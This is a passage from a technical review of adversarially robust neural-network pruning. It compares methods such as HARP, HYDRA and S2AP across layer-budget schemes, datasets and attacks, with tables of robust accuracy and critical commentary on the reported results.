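HARP raises $\gamma$ in steps during the search. On CIFAR-10 each step is 0.01, so the initial penalty of 9 adds only 0.09 to the loss, and the scores can adapt before most of the weights are pruned. In one VGG16 run, the network reached 99% sparsity when $\gamma$ was 0.11, and the rest of the search improved robustness at the target size. Steps of 1.0 limited robustness. With steps of 0.005 the network reached the target later, and with steps of 0.001 it never did. The search takes 20 epochs, the same as HYDRA's.

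### Learning the scores or the budgets

The earlier comparison of HARP with its two reduced versions covered only PGD training. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the table adds TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and MART, which emphasizes misclassified images more. The table gives robust accuracy against ten-step PGD.

| Training | Sparsity | Learned budgets, magnitude order | Learned scores, equal budgets | Both learned |
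|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 46.74 | 39.80 | 48.71 |
| TRADES | 99% | 44.52 | 41.79 | 48.01 |
| MART | 99% | 48.64 | 41.46 | 51.09 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 28.02 | 34.03 | 37.36 |
| TRADES | 99.9% | 26.95 | 31.51 | 34.64 |
| MART | 99.9% | 30.68 | 36.29 | 39.39 |

At 99% sparsity, training 16 budgets improved robustness more than training 15.3 million scores. With PGD training, the version with learned budgets scored 6.9 points higher than the version with learned scores, and it came within a point of the dense network's 47.6%. The ordering was the same with the two variants of adversarial training.

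At 99.9% the order reverses, and learned scores with equal budgets lead by 4.6 to 6.0 points. This reversal is doubtful, because learned scores with equal budgets are essentially HYDRA, yet the same paper reports lower results for HYDRA at this sparsity. At 99% sparsity the two give similar results on VGG16 with PGD training, 39.8% for learned scores with equal budgets and 41.5% for HYDRA. At 99.9% the figures are 34.0% and 20.6%, and on ResNet-18 they are 35.9% and 26.3%. Zhao and Wressnegger don't explain the difference. The 34.0% is more surprising than the 20.6%, since equal budgets leave two weights in VGG16's first layer at this sparsity. If HYDRA's results are right, learned budgets do better at both sparsities.

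This doubt doesn't affect the earlier finding that adding learned scores to learned budgets helps much more at 99.9% than at 99%, because that comparison doesn't include the disputed version.

ResNet-18 follows the same pattern with PGD training. With TRADES at 99% pruning, however, learned scores with equal budgets (46.4%) did slightly better than learned budgets with magnitude order (45.1%). The ResNet-18 results for TRADES and MART at 99.9% are unusable because they repeat the 99% figures exactly. They list HARP at 50.2% and 50.8%, while the paper's main comparison gives 37.4% and 41.9%.

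The experiment also lacks a fourth version that combines magnitude order with equal budgets, so the table can't show whether learned scores help more when the budgets are poor.

### Fixed budgets from a formula

Budgets can also come from a formula, with no training. ERK and LAMP are two such rules from research on ordinary pruning. ERK looks only at a layer's shape. For a convolutional layer with $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels and filters of $k$ by $k$, it sets

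$$a_l\propto\frac{c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}+2k}{c_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{out}}\,k^2}.$$

VGG16's first layer gets a share about 97 times as large as that of a layer connecting 512 channels to 512 others.

LAMP scores each trained weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large in magnitude. It then ranks these scores across the whole network. In a layer with weights of size 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 1, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.01. The scores still rank weights within a layer by magnitude, so LAMP changes only how many weights each layer keeps. The largest weight in every layer scores 1, which prevents any layer from emptying early.

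Zhao and Wressnegger tried ERK and LAMP budgets with HYDRA and ADMM-based pruning, both of which had originally used equal budgets. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 for equal, ERK and LAMP budgets, in that order. The PGD results for HYDRA with equal budgets at 99.9% sparsity come from the paper's main comparison, because the paper's table of budgets gives results from a different attack for that case.

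| Network | Sparsity | ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 42.3 / 48.4 / 48.3 | 45.8 / 49.2 / 50.1 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 20.6 / 33.1 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 35.1 / 35.9 | 39.4 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 37.5 / 43.3 / 46.4 | 41.5 / 45.1 / 48.0 | 48.7 |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 17.5 / 29.1 / 32.4 | 20.6 / 34.3 / 36.0 | 37.4 |

In all four cases, ADMM with LAMP budgets beat HYDRA with the same budget in every layer, by 2.5 to 11.8 points, so changing the budgets mattered more here than changing the method that picks the weights. Changing the budgets also narrowed the gap between the two methods in three cases. On VGG16 at 99% sparsity, for example, HYDRA's lead over ADMM fell from 3.9 points to 1.6 with LAMP. But on VGG16 at 99.9%, the lead grew from 3.1 points to 3.6 with LAMP and 5.2 with ERK.

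At 99% sparsity, HARP is less than a point ahead of HYDRA with LAMP budgets. LAMP's formula takes almost no compute, yet it does nearly as well as learned budgets on CIFAR-10 at this sparsity. The small gap also suggests that HARP's gradual start adds little, since HYDRA prunes to the final sparsity at once. But on ResNet-18 at 99.9% sparsity, HARP leads by 3.5 points.

HARP is far less sensitive to its starting budgets than HYDRA is to its starting scores. When Zhao and Wressnegger initialized HARP's budgets with ERK or LAMP, final robust accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

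*Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, used reinforcement learning to set each layer's budget. An agent went through the layers in order and chose a share for each. Its reward was the sum of clean and robust accuracy on held-out images after magnitude pruning. Using these budgets in HYDRA raised the robust accuracy of VGG16 at 99% sparsity from 39.4% to 41.4%, a much smaller gain than LAMP's 6.5 points in the later experiment. The gains were far larger when HYDRA pruned whole channels. With a tenth of the channels left, its VGG16 rose from chance level to 38.7%.

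### Where the budgets go

On VGG16 at 99.9% sparsity, HARP, LAMP and ERK keep the same total number of weights but distribute them differently across layers. HARP preserves more of the layers at the front and back of the network, LAMP preserves more of the middle, and ERK keeps a large part of the first fully connected layer. At 99% sparsity, HARP mostly preserves the first six layers and the last one.

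Results from BCS-P, which samples connections while training a network from scratch, show how much the input layer matters. BCS-P can keep a different fraction of the weights in each layer, but in practice the fractions came out almost equal. At 99.9% sparsity, its VGG16 kept two of the 1,728 weights in the first layer and performed at chance. Starting BCS-P from LAMP's per-layer fractions raised robust accuracy from 10.0% to 30.3%.

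On ImageNet, the formulas did harm. The table gives AutoAttack results for ResNet-50 at a limit of 4/255, where the dense network scored 28.8%.

| Sparsity | HYDRA, equal budgets | HYDRA, ERK | HYDRA, LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| 99% | 10.0 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 11.2 |

Clean accuracy fell as well, by 3.5 to 5.3 points. HARP kept more weights in the early layers and in the last layer, which separates 1,000 classes. Zhao and Wressnegger think this preserves more of the information at the input and output. The result supports learning the budgets, because a rule that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on another dataset and network.

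Experiments on ordinary accuracy also suggest that a good split has to suit the network. *Relative Repairability* (2026) compared several splits on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each followed by a light repair without full retraining. Equal shares did badly at 90% to 95% sparsity. So did a single magnitude cutoff for the whole network, even though it gives layers uneven budgets. ERK did much better. At 97.5% sparsity, every split left the network close to chance accuracy.

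### How much credit the scores deserve

The 2020 comparison between HYDRA and magnitude pruning was fair in that both methods had the same budget of weights for each layer. But those budgets hurt both methods, and part of HYDRA's lead probably came from working better in layers that kept too few weights. If so, better budgets should narrow that lead.

The 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues tested this with LAMP. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

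| Network | Sparsity | Magnitude, equal budgets | Magnitude, LAMP | HYDRA, equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 39.7 | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 30.0 | 37.0 | 38.8 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 35.5 | 40.1 | 43.8 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 32.5 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 27.5 | 33.1 | 35.6 |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP closed 79% of the gap to HYDRA on ResNet-18 and 69% on VGG16, without searching for a mask. At lower sparsities it closed between 49% and 68%. HYDRA still did better in every case, so equal budgets don't explain its whole lead.

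FlyingBird, another method in the benchmark, doesn't train scores, but it beat HYDRA in all six of these settings. It deletes small weights during training, restores others where the gradient is large, and lets the layer budgets change. FlyingBird and HARP were the only methods above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on both networks, and Piras and colleagues suspect that their layer budgets are the reason. But FlyingBird also keeps training the weights as it prunes, so the budgets may not be the only reason for its success.

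One benchmark comparison favors learned scores. At 99% sparsity, HARP beat magnitude pruning with LAMP by 8.5 points on ResNet-18 and 9.0 on VGG16, but in HARP's own experiment with PGD training, learned scores added only 2.0 to 3.7 points to learned budgets. Different dense networks may explain much of the benchmark's larger gap, since HARP's were more robust than HYDRA's and the benchmark doesn't list those used for magnitude pruning. HARP's own experiment deserves more weight because it varied one part at a time.

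Learned scores therefore beat magnitude pruning when both methods use equal budgets across layers. If only magnitude pruning gets better budgets, the outcome depends on which budgets it gets. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, magnitude order with HARP's learned budgets beat learned scores with equal budgets in five of six cases, but magnitude order with LAMP budgets was about two points behind HYDRA. The robust loss can help even without learned scores, because HARP uses it to train the budgets. Good budgets don't always require the robust loss, though, since LAMP budgets also improved HYDRA and ADMM.

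### HARP against HYDRA under AutoAttack

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP and HYDRA from the same dense networks. The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Dense | HYDRA, 99% | HARP, 99% | HYDRA, 99.9% | HARP, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 45.30 | 40.89 | 45.58 | 23.97 | 34.32 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.48 | 41.99 | 45.53 | 24.18 | 32.32 |
| VGG16, PGD | 42.12 | 36.15 | 42.48 | 19.74 | 32.16 |
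| VGG16, TRADES | 45.09 | 35.67 | 42.65 | 18.46 | 29.21 |

HARP deleted 99% of the weights without losing robust accuracy under PGD training, but it lost 2.4 and 4.0 points under TRADES, where the dense networks were stronger. HARP beat HYDRA by 3.5 to 7.0 points at 99% pruning and by 8.1 to 12.4 points at 99.9%, well beyond the reported margins of error.

HARP helps less at moderate sparsity, where giving every layer the same budget does less damage. In the 2024 benchmark, HYDRA's VGG16 was more robust than HARP's by 1.0 point at 90% sparsity and 1.4 points at 95%, even though HARP's dense network had been 2.3 points better. Among the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird usually to those around 8/255, and HYDRA to large ones. But when Piras and colleagues reran HARP and HYDRA with TRADES training in 2025, HARP led in 11 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10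 and trailed by 0.1 points in the other.

HARP's robustness gain on ImageNet is small. In the 2023 experiments, it led by 2.7 points at 90% sparsity and by 1.2 at 99%, where both methods had lost more than half of the dense network's robustness. HARP improved clean accuracy more, from 27.0% to 34.6% at 99% sparsity. In the 2025 rerun, its robustness lead was 3.9 points at 90% and 1.5 at 99%.

HARP sometimes loses to HYDRA on SVHN. Its VGG16 led HYDRA's by about six points at 99% sparsity, but its ResNet-18 was only level with HYDRA's after PGD training and fell behind after TRADES training, scoring 36.4% under AutoAttack compared with 40.7%. Under ordinary PGD, the TRADES-trained HARP network was ahead, with 57.8% compared with 49.1%. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack therefore lowered HARP's score by 21 points and HYDRA's by eight. It lowered the dense network's score by 15 points, so PGD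 was already a poor test of that network before pruning. HARP's results also varied more between runs, with a margin of 2.4 points compared with 0.4 for HYDRA.

The 2025 rerun confirmed the weakness. On SVHN, HYDRA beat HARP by 1.2 to 12.3 points at all four sparsities from 80% to 99% on both ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, while HARP won every comparison on VGG16. HARP's two inventors co-wrote that study, so it is unlikely to be biased against HARP. Neither study explains why HARP does worse on these residual networks.

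HARP also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. When Piras and colleagues pruned a vision transformer in 2025, they used HYDRA because they thought HARP's way of setting budgets would need a complete redesign. Learned budgets can work in transformers, at least when no attack is involved. *GroupMask* (2026) compared learned and equal budgets in a language model at 50% sparsity, with the same data and training schedule. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.30 with learned budgets and 10.02 with equal ones. About half of the variation in the learned budgets was between different types of layer within a block, so a single budget for each block would have missed it.

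## S2AP and the stability of the learned mask

HYDRA and HARP keep only the weights whose scores lie above a cutoff. In October 2025, Piras and colleagues argued that this makes the search fragile. If two weights score 0.0501 and 0.0499 and the cutoff lies between them, lowering the first score by 0.0002 and raising the second by the same amount swaps which weight is kept. A large layer has many scores this close to the cutoff, so a small update can replace many weights at once. The search may settle on scores that give a low robust loss even though slightly different scores would give a much higher one.

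Their remedy, S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning), looks for scores whose loss stays low when the scores change slightly. It can be added to any method that trains scores, and they tested it with HYDRA, HARP and scratch tickets. Piras (2025) had already proposed a related approach, FLat Adversarial Pruning, in a doctoral thesis that January.

### Sharpness in score space

Let $L(s)$ be the robust loss of the network masked by scores $s$. Its sharpness is the largest rise that a small change $\nu$ in the scores can cause:

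$$\max_{\nu\ \text{small}}\ L(s+\nu)-L(s).$$

S2AP trains the scores to lower the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ L(s+z).$$

Here $s_l$ and $z_l$ are the scores in layer $l$ and their perturbation, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the perturbation. The problem has the same form as adversarial training, but with a worst-case change to the scores as well as to the images.

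Piras and colleagues set $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.0075, but even the smallest value can alter a mask noticeably. If the scores in a layer follow a bell curve and the sparsity is 99%, a change with $\gamma=0.001$ could replace about 0.3% of the kept weights when spread evenly over all the scores, and about 11% when concentrated on the scores nearest the cutoff.

They also measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. Strictly, a loss that changes only in jumps has no useful curvature. The first measure avoids this problem because it compares the losses of actual masks. The eigenvalue calculation presumably relies on the straight-through estimator, which would make the matrix entry for weights $j$ and $l$ equal to $\theta_j\theta_l H_{jl}$. These are the interactions between weights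 that HYDRA's first-order estimate leaves out.

### The algorithm

For each batch of images, the search takes five steps:

1. Build the mask from the current scores and attack the masked network with ten-step PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the scores, and take one step in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the perturbation $z$.
3. In each layer, shrink $z_l$ to length $\gamma\|s_l\|$ if it is longer.
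4. Add $z$ to the scores, compute the gradient at this perturbed point, and update the scores to lower the loss there.
5. Subtract $z$ again.

The printed algorithm subtracts $z$ without first adding it, but the text describes the order given here. The limit in step 3 applies to each layer separately because scores differ in size between layers. A single limit could have no effect in one layer and overwhelm the scores in another.

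The first five of the 20 search epochs use the ordinary score update, and the perturbation starts in the sixth. The algorithm keeps the scores that gave the lowest robust loss, then fixes the mask.

S2AP also changes fine-tuning by applying adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method for training dense networks, to the weights that remain after pruning. For each batch, it shifts these weights slightly to raise the loss, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. The final networks therefore differ from ordinary HYDRA or HARP networks in both their masks and their fine-tuning.

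### Results under AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues trained all the HYDRA and HARP networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, with standard deviations.

| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 |
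| ResNet-18 | 99% | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 43.07 ± 0.23 | 43.57 ± 0.06 | 45.53 ± 0.47 | 46.26 ± 0.41 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 33.24 ± 1.44 | 34.09 ± 1.04 | 41.38 ± 0.88 | 42.04 ± 0.36 |
| WRN-28-4 | 90% | 50.17 ± 0.35 | 50.40 ± 0.67 | 50.52 ± 0.51 | 51.83 ± 0.71 |
| WRN-28-4 | 99% | 42.28 ± 0.58 | 42.01 ± 0.64 | 44.68 ± 0.82 | 44.93 ± 0.27 |

With the results at 80% and 95% sparsity included, S2AP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was 0.7 points and the largest was 1.3. Many of these gains are small relative to the variation between runs. For HYDRA's ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, for example, the gain is 1.1 points, while the two standard deviations combine to about 1.9. The gain exceeds the combined standard deviation in eight of HARP's 12 comparisons but only two of HYDRA's. Even so, 23 gains out of 24 would be very unlikely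 if S2AP had no effect.

The choice of $\gamma$ may have inflated the gains a little. For each network and dataset, Piras and colleagues tried six values at 90% sparsity and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. If six equally good settings varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would score about 0.6 points above their average. HARP's average gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.0 point at 90% sparsity and still 0.8 at the other sparsities, where they reused the same $\gamma$, so the selection probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

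The claim of consistent improvement is weaker on SVHN, where S2AP won 20 of 24 comparisons. WRN-28-4 gave the most erratic results.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42.95 | 44.64 | 36.73 | 43.53 |
| 90% | 36.29 | 38.32 | 34.70 | 31.00 |
| 95% | 43.99 | 38.89 | 31.66 | 33.15 |
| 99% | 31.24 | 42.43 | 30.09 | 36.26 |

S2AP lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy by 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11.2 points at 99%. The standard deviations are about one point or less, yet HYDRA's results without S2AP change by 7 to 13 points from one sparsity to the next. Something other than sparsity must be affecting these networks, so the large gains and losses are weak evidence of S2AP's effect.

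S2AP did best on ImageNet. It improved ResNet-50 in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and each gain exceeded the combined standard deviation. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's robust accuracy rose from 20.1% to 24.2% and its clean accuracy from 48.1% to 54.9%. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. The paper gives 8/255 as the limit for every test, but reports 36.8% for a dense network supplied by Zhao and Wressnegger, whose own AutoAttack result for a dense ResNet-50 was 28.8% at 4/255. A network should not score higher under a stronger attack, so the limit or the attack was probably different.

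### Masks before fine-tuning

Piras and colleagues also tested the networks right after the search, while the kept weights still had their original values. The table shows robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Each pair lists the original method first, then S2AP.

| Dataset and network | Method and sparsity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | HYDRA, 99% | 20.54 / 29.67 | 33.24 / 34.09 |
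| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | HARP, 99% | 24.22 / 36.41 | 41.38 / 42.04 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | HARP, 95% | 40.21 / 39.13 | 44.74 / 45.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | HARP, 95% | 49.04 / 48.43 | 48.29 / 49.50 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-4 | HYDRA, 95% | 48.01 / 48.35 | 43.99 / 38.89 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-4 | HYDRA, 99% | 40.57 / 38.84 | 31.24 / 42.43 |

Before fine-tuning, S2AP's mask for VGG16 at 99% sparsity was better by 9.1 points with HYDRA and 12.2 with HARP, but fine-tuning reduced both leads to less than a point. The HYDRA mask was also an unusually weak baseline, at 20.5%. In 2020, the same kind of network scored 35.8% under PGD before fine-tuning, and a stronger attack alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

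For both of HARP's CIFAR-10 networks in the table at 95% sparsity, S2AP's masks were slightly worse than HARP's before fine-tuning, but its final networks were about a point better, so S2AP's fine-tuning probably produced the gain. Fine-tuning also explains the extreme SVHN results. At 99% sparsity, S2AP's mask started 1.7 points behind HYDRA's and finished 11.2 points ahead, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered HYDRA's robustness by more than nine points.

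The experiments lack a control that combines ordinary HYDRA or HARP masks with the new fine-tuning, so the final results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the mask.

Scratch tickets give cleaner evidence because no fine-tuning follows the search. S2AP improved them in 18 of 24 comparisons. Most of the gains were below 0.6 points, excluding those for VGG16, whose tickets barely worked on CIFAR-10. S2AP lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 32.7% to 31.1% at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Overall, a more stable search seems to help masks on random weights as well, but only slightly.

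### Perturbing weights instead of scores

Adversarial weight perturbation could also guide the mask search, so Piras and colleagues compared it with S2AP using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy before fine-tuning. Its column for the unperturbed search comes from their separate test of masks.

| Method | Sparsity | No perturbation | Perturbed weights | Perturbed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
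| HYDRA | 80% | 48.56 | 46.12 | 48.98 |
| HYDRA | 90% | 47.41 | 45.19 | 48.06 |
| HYDRA | 95% | 45.55 | 42.77 | 45.61 |
| HYDRA | 99% | 35.15 | 34.34 | 36.74 |
| HARP | 80% | 48.88 | 47.32 | 49.55 |
| HARP | 90% | 49.42 | 47.80 | 49.60 |
| HARP | 95% | 49.04 | 46.91 | 48.43 |
| HARP | 99% | 40.99 | 40.35 | 41.86 |

Perturbing scores beat perturbing weights in every row, by 1.5 to 2.9 points. But most of this lead exists because perturbing weights did worse than no perturbation. Perturbing scores beat the ordinary search by only about half a point on average.

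The extra computation is modest. S2AP adds one gradient computation to the eleven in an ordinary update, which would increase the time by about 9%. Measured search times rose by 6% to 23%. For example, they rose from 3.27 to 3.96 hours for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 15.1 to 17.1 hours for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Most of the percentages in the paper are slightly too low because they divide the added time by the search time with S2AP instead of the time without it. The measured times exclude fine-tuning, which runs for five times as many epochs on CIFAR-10 and needs its own extra gradient computation.

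### Whether stability causes the gain

Piras and colleagues measured the stability of a search by how far its mask moves from the first one:

$$h_t=\frac{\text{number of entries that differ between } m_0 \text{ and } m_t}{\text{number of entries in the mask}},$$

where $m_0$ is the first mask and $m_t$ the mask at epoch $t$. A lower $h_t$ means a more stable search. If the number of kept weights stays fixed, $h_t$ can reach at most 40% at 80% sparsity and 2% at 99%. At 99%, an $h_t$ of 1% means that the search has replaced half of the kept weights. HARP also changes its layer budgets during the search, which can add to the distance.

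With ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, S2AP's masks generally stayed closer to the first mask. The difference appeared as soon as the five warm-up epochs ended, so the score perturbation almost certainly caused it.

It is less clear that staying close to the first mask improves robustness. HYDRA starts from the magnitude mask. Magnitude pruning never changes that mask, so it is perfectly stable by this measure, yet it is less robust than HYDRA. A very low learning rate would also keep $h_t$ low without finding a better mask. The measure also doesn't distinguish a search that keeps swapping the same weights in and out from one that moves steadily toward a better mask.

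VGG16 is a counterexample within the study. Ordinary searches on this network were often more stable than S2AP's, particularly at lower sparsities. S2AP still gave higher final robust accuracy in all eight VGG16 comparisons on CIFAR-10, and its masks at 80% sparsity were about a point better even before fine-tuning.

The gains in robustness don't closely match the reductions in sharpness either. S2AP usually reduced sharpness. With HARP on VGG16 at 90% sparsity, however, perturbing S2AP's scores raised the loss slightly more at all five perturbation sizes tested, yet S2AP's mask was 0.4 points more robust. At 95%, S2AP's scores were less sharp, but its mask was 1.1 points less robust. The 12.2-point gain at 99% came with only about a 4% reduction in sharpness at the smallest perturbation size.

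Walter and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where a network is confidently wrong. A network can therefore have a flat loss without being resistant to attack, though their work doesn't concern pruning scores.

S2AP also helps when every stage uses clean images. It raised clean accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 points on average. This is close to its average gain under attack, which suggests S2AP improves score training in general. To test whether stability is the reason, researchers could lower HYDRA's learning rate until its masks move as little as S2AP's, then compare robustness after the same fine-tuning.

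### HYDRA's results in 2020 and 2025

HYDRA looks much weaker in the S2AP experiments than in the original ones by Sehwag and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sparsity | 2020, PGD | 2020, AutoAttack | 2025, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Dense | 51.9 | 48.3 | 45.1 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 48.7 | 44.8 | 40.8 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 41.7 | – | 33.2 |
| WRN-28-4 | Dense | 57.2 | – | 50.1 |
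| WRN-28-4 | 95% | 54.2 | – | 49.2 |
| WRN-28-4 | 99% | 47.3 | – | 42.3 |

For VGG16 at 95% sparsity, the stronger attack explains about half of the eight-point difference. Most of the rest existed before pruning, since the dense network from 2020 was already 3.2 points more robust under AutoAttack. A likely reason is that the 2020 work used extra training images, while the 2025 study lists only the standard datasets.

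HYDRA's results also differ between later studies, and neither the attack nor the extra images can explain this. At 99% sparsity with TRADES training, Zhao and Wressnegger measured 42.0% for HYDRA's ResNet-18 under AutoAttack in 2023, while the 2025 study reported 36.1%, although the dense networks scored almost the same. The 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues gave 38.8%. For VGG16, the dense networks had identical scores in 2023 and 2025, but HYDRA's result at 99% sparsity fell from 35.7% to 33.2%. These differences are larger than S2AP's typical gain, so comparing S2AP with HYDRA figures from another paper would be misleading. On SVHN, however, the 2023 and 2025 results for HYDRA's ResNet-18 were 40.7% and 40.8%.

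### Transformers and later work

Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer, which splits each CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches and processes them through eight layers. They used HYDRA to prune every linear layer except the final classifier.

| Sparsity | HYDRA, clean / robust | HYDRA with S2AP, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.9 / 26.5 | 64.5 / 27.9 |
| 40% | 63.9 / 25.3 | 64.1 / 26.3 |
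| 50% | 63.0 / 24.7 | 63.9 / 25.9 |

The gains of 1.1 to 1.4 points resemble those in convolutional networks, but the results have no standard deviations. The transformer was also much less robust than the convolutional networks. With half of its roughly 14 million weights left, it scored lower than HYDRA's VGG16 with about 153,000 weights. The experiment includes no magnitude-pruned transformer, so it doesn't show that learned scores are a better basis than magnitude for choosing weights in this architecture. The paper calls this the first adversarial pruning of a transformer, but Zheng and colleagues had learned robust masks for the language model BERT in 2022.

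*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces C-SAM, the closest later method, which was developed for natural changes such as a different facial expression. C-SAM also freezes the weights during the search, but it gives each weight a mask value between zero and one and adds random noise to these values. One of its losses penalizes differences between the predictions made with two noisy masks. On a dataset of celebrity faces at 50% sparsity, removing this loss lowered the number of images that passed a statistical robustness test from 74 to 68, out of only 100 tested. C-SAM scored well above HYDRA, but HYDRA trains against pixel attacks, which He and Chen did not test.

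Their experiments also show that HYDRA's starting rule doesn't suit every learned mask. The rule divides each weight's absolute value by the largest in its layer, and C-SAM reached 0.5% accuracy when it started from those values. HYDRA uses its scores only for ranking, but C-SAM multiplies the weights by its mask values during the search, so small starting values probably shrink most of the network's signals. Starting the mask at one for the largest 30% of weights in each layer solved the problem.

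Other work from 2026 covers only part of what HYDRA and S2AP do. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) makes training less sensitive to weight changes while pruning up to 90% of the weights, but it tests on corrupted images instead of attacks. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) learns masks without a robust loss, to help networks recognize objects in unfamiliar visual styles. At 80% sparsity, its network kept 70.9% accuracy on unseen styles under a one-step attack of 2/255, versus 62.7% for the dense network. One-step attacks are weak, so this is limited evidence that such masks protect against stronger ones.

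No study from 2026 appears to have used scores trained on a robust loss to prune a larger vision transformer. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) examined one such model, ViT-B, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that 5% of its parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient. The method uses this pattern to choose which weights to train, not which to delete. The finding doesn't show that the other 95% can be pruned, because a weight with a small gradient may need little further training and still be essential to the network.
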